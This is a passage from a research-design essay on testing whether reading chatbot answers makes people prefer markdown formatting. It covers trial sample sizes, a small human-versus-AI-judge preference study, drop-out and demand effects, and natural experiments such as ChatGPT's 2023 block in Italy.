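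Google's ad studies suggest that the quality of what people see could matter more than the amount. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became more or less inclined to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Seeing many ads had no fixed effect, because people responded to what they had learned from earlier ones.

The predictive version needs wrong answers, so researchers should use trivia and simple sums instead of people's own questions about money or health, and tell participants afterwards which answers were false. Trivia and sums make the training less like ordinary chatbot use. The predictive version could be a separate, shorter experiment alongside the eight-week trial.

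### Matched pairs and the number of people needed

The size of the trial depends on how often people choose formatting to begin with. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) mainly studies AI judges, language models that evaluate other models' answers, but it includes a small test of human preferences for comparison. Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose, with the sides randomized. For each pair, they chose the answer they would prefer to read and use.

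The two raters picked markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, with a margin of error of about 13 points. One chose it 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Soumik excluded a second volunteer, who had chosen the first answer in all 30 pairs. Four of the five AI judges chose markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

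Soumik concludes that those four judges are biased rather than just recognising text that is easier to read. Two readers are too few to establish what people in general prefer, especially when one of them designed the study, and Soumik did not test comprehension. The result is compatible with people having a modest preference for markdown or no preference for it. The study also cannot show whether exposure affects preference, because it measured each person's preference once and did not vary or record how much chatbot text they had read.

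A starting point of about 55% is therefore reasonable but uncertain. Suppose researchers want to detect a rise from 55% to 60%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that is only chance, and want an 80% probability of finding a real one. The number of independent votes each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.55 and p₂ is 0.60, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. The result is about 1,530 votes per group.

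Votes from one person are not independent, because someone who likes bullets will tend to choose them repeatedly. If each person casts m votes and the correlation between two votes from the same person is r, the required number of votes grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 votes each and a correlation of 0.1, this is 2.9. Each group then needs about 4,440 votes, or 222 people.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, though Caoui's estimate of how much people's taste for bold text varies implies roughly the same value. The correlation could be higher when one version has no formatting and the other has a lot. At 0.3, the trial would need about 513 people per group. More votes per person would help only a little, because even with unlimited votes and a correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 153 people.

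The test before the trial makes the comparison more precise, because researchers can subtract the tastes people arrived with. If tastes changed only because of the app, the trial would need just under 120 people per group instead of 222. Tastes probably fluctuate for other reasons too, so the reduction would be smaller.

Comparing two effects takes many more people than detecting one. To test whether the exposure effect is five points larger in light users than in heavy ones, researchers would need about 444 people in each of the four combinations of exposure and usage, or 1,776 in total, compared with 444 for the simple trial. The same applies to testing whether exposure matters more when formatting predicts correctness.

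### Outside use, guessing and drop-out

Participants would still see chatbot answers elsewhere. In the trial with OpenAI, 47% of the people analyzed already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. If both groups read the same amount of formatted text outside the trial, the gap in exposure would stay at 560 answers. But people in the plain group who miss bullets may turn to another chatbot. If that group read 300 more formatted answers elsewhere than the other group did, the gap would shrink to 260, and the expected effect would shrink by more than half.

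Asking how often people use other chatbots would not fix this, because chatbots format their answers differently. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) described ChatGPT at the time as using elaborate markdown and Claude as using minimal structure. A browser extension could count the formatted answers a person reads, or apply the assigned layout to every chatbot they open, but only on devices where they install it.

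Participants may also guess the study's purpose, because someone who has read plain text for eight weeks and is then offered pairs that differ only in layout will soon suspect what is being tested. Giving both groups the same pairs does not solve this, because each group may form a different idea of which answer the researchers want. Researchers could mix in pairs that differ in tone or accuracy, and ask people at the end what they thought the study was for. They could also observe a choice with consequences, such as which layout people select for a further month of free use. Kirk and colleagues similarly let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did.

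Drop-out can undo random assignment. If people who like bullet points quit the plain app, those who remain will have a weaker taste for formatting, and the difference between the groups will look like an effect of exposure. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. In the trial of warm and cold models, 1,820 of 2,028 people reached the final session, and drop-out did not differ between settings. That trial paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for finished weeks, and allowed one missed session a week.

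To end with 222 people per group, researchers would need to enrol about 250 per group at the second trial's retention rate, or about 575 at the first's. Enrolling more people doesn't remove the bias from dropout, so researchers should also invite everyone assigned to a group to take the final test, pay them for it even if they stopped using the app, and include them all in the main comparison.

Eight weeks may also be too short. A rise from 55% to 60% after 560 answers corresponds to an exposure effect of about 0.37 per thousand answers. Earlier examples assumed an effect of 0.05, which would raise the share from 55% to only about 55.7% over the same 560 answers. Detecting that rise would take almost 12,000 people per group. A trial of practical size could therefore detect a taste that grows quickly but would miss one that builds up over years. A null result would set an upper limit on the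 speed of habituation, but it would not show that exposure has no effect.

Light users are especially useful. If most of the change in preference comes in the first few hundred answers, they should show it, while heavy users may already have gone through it.

### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers who cannot recruit novices could study only heavy users. For a couple of months, half would get chatbot answers in plain text while the other half kept using their usual chatbots. Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers before and after. If the preference for formatting weakened more in the plain-text group, that would suggest recent exposure had been sustaining it.

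An unchanged taste would be harder to interpret. People might have acquired it from chatbots and kept it, as they would with a learned cue or a firmly established norm, or they might have had it all along. The switch to plain text could also irritate people and make them want bullets more for a while. The plain text would also have to be well written, because an extension that only strips the marks from a bulleted answer leaves fragments, which people may dislike whether or not they are used to bullets.

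A waiting-list design provides a comparison group with little extra work. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, switch now and the other half switch two months later, and everyone takes the first two tests on the same dates. Switching everybody at once would take even less work, but it would leave no one to show what would have happened without the switch.

Sometimes a provider changes its chatbot's style, as in the earlier example of the switch from bullets to prose. Researchers could then study very large numbers of people who had not chosen the new style. But they would need to have tested those people before the change, and providers do not always announce changes in advance. A standing panel could provide that earlier test if its members judged a few stored pairs of answers every month and reported which chatbot they mainly used. Arena votes could serve the same purpose if sites asked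 visitors which chatbot they mainly use.

A new default style also often arrives with a new model, whose answers may be more or less accurate or helpful. Using stored answer pairs keeps that difference out of the test, but users will still have experienced it. If the new model's answers are both plainer and more accurate, users may learn to trust plain text. Their votes would then change because they treat plainness as a sign of accuracy, not because they have come to like it. Optional style settings are less useful than changed defaults, because people who choose a terse style already differ from those who don't.

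Suspending a chatbot removes users' exposure to it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the Italian data-protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. In principle, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries. However, Chatbot Arena opened only a few days before the service returned, so it has no votes from before the block.

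Even with such votes, the block would probably have been too short. Someone who would have read five answers a day missed about 140. With an exposure effect of 0.05 per thousand, that would lower the share of votes for formatted answers by about 0.2 percentage points, less than even a very large arena could reliably detect. Some people could also get round the block with software that hides their location. A similar ban today might remove even less exposure to formatting, since people could switch to another chatbot with a similar style.
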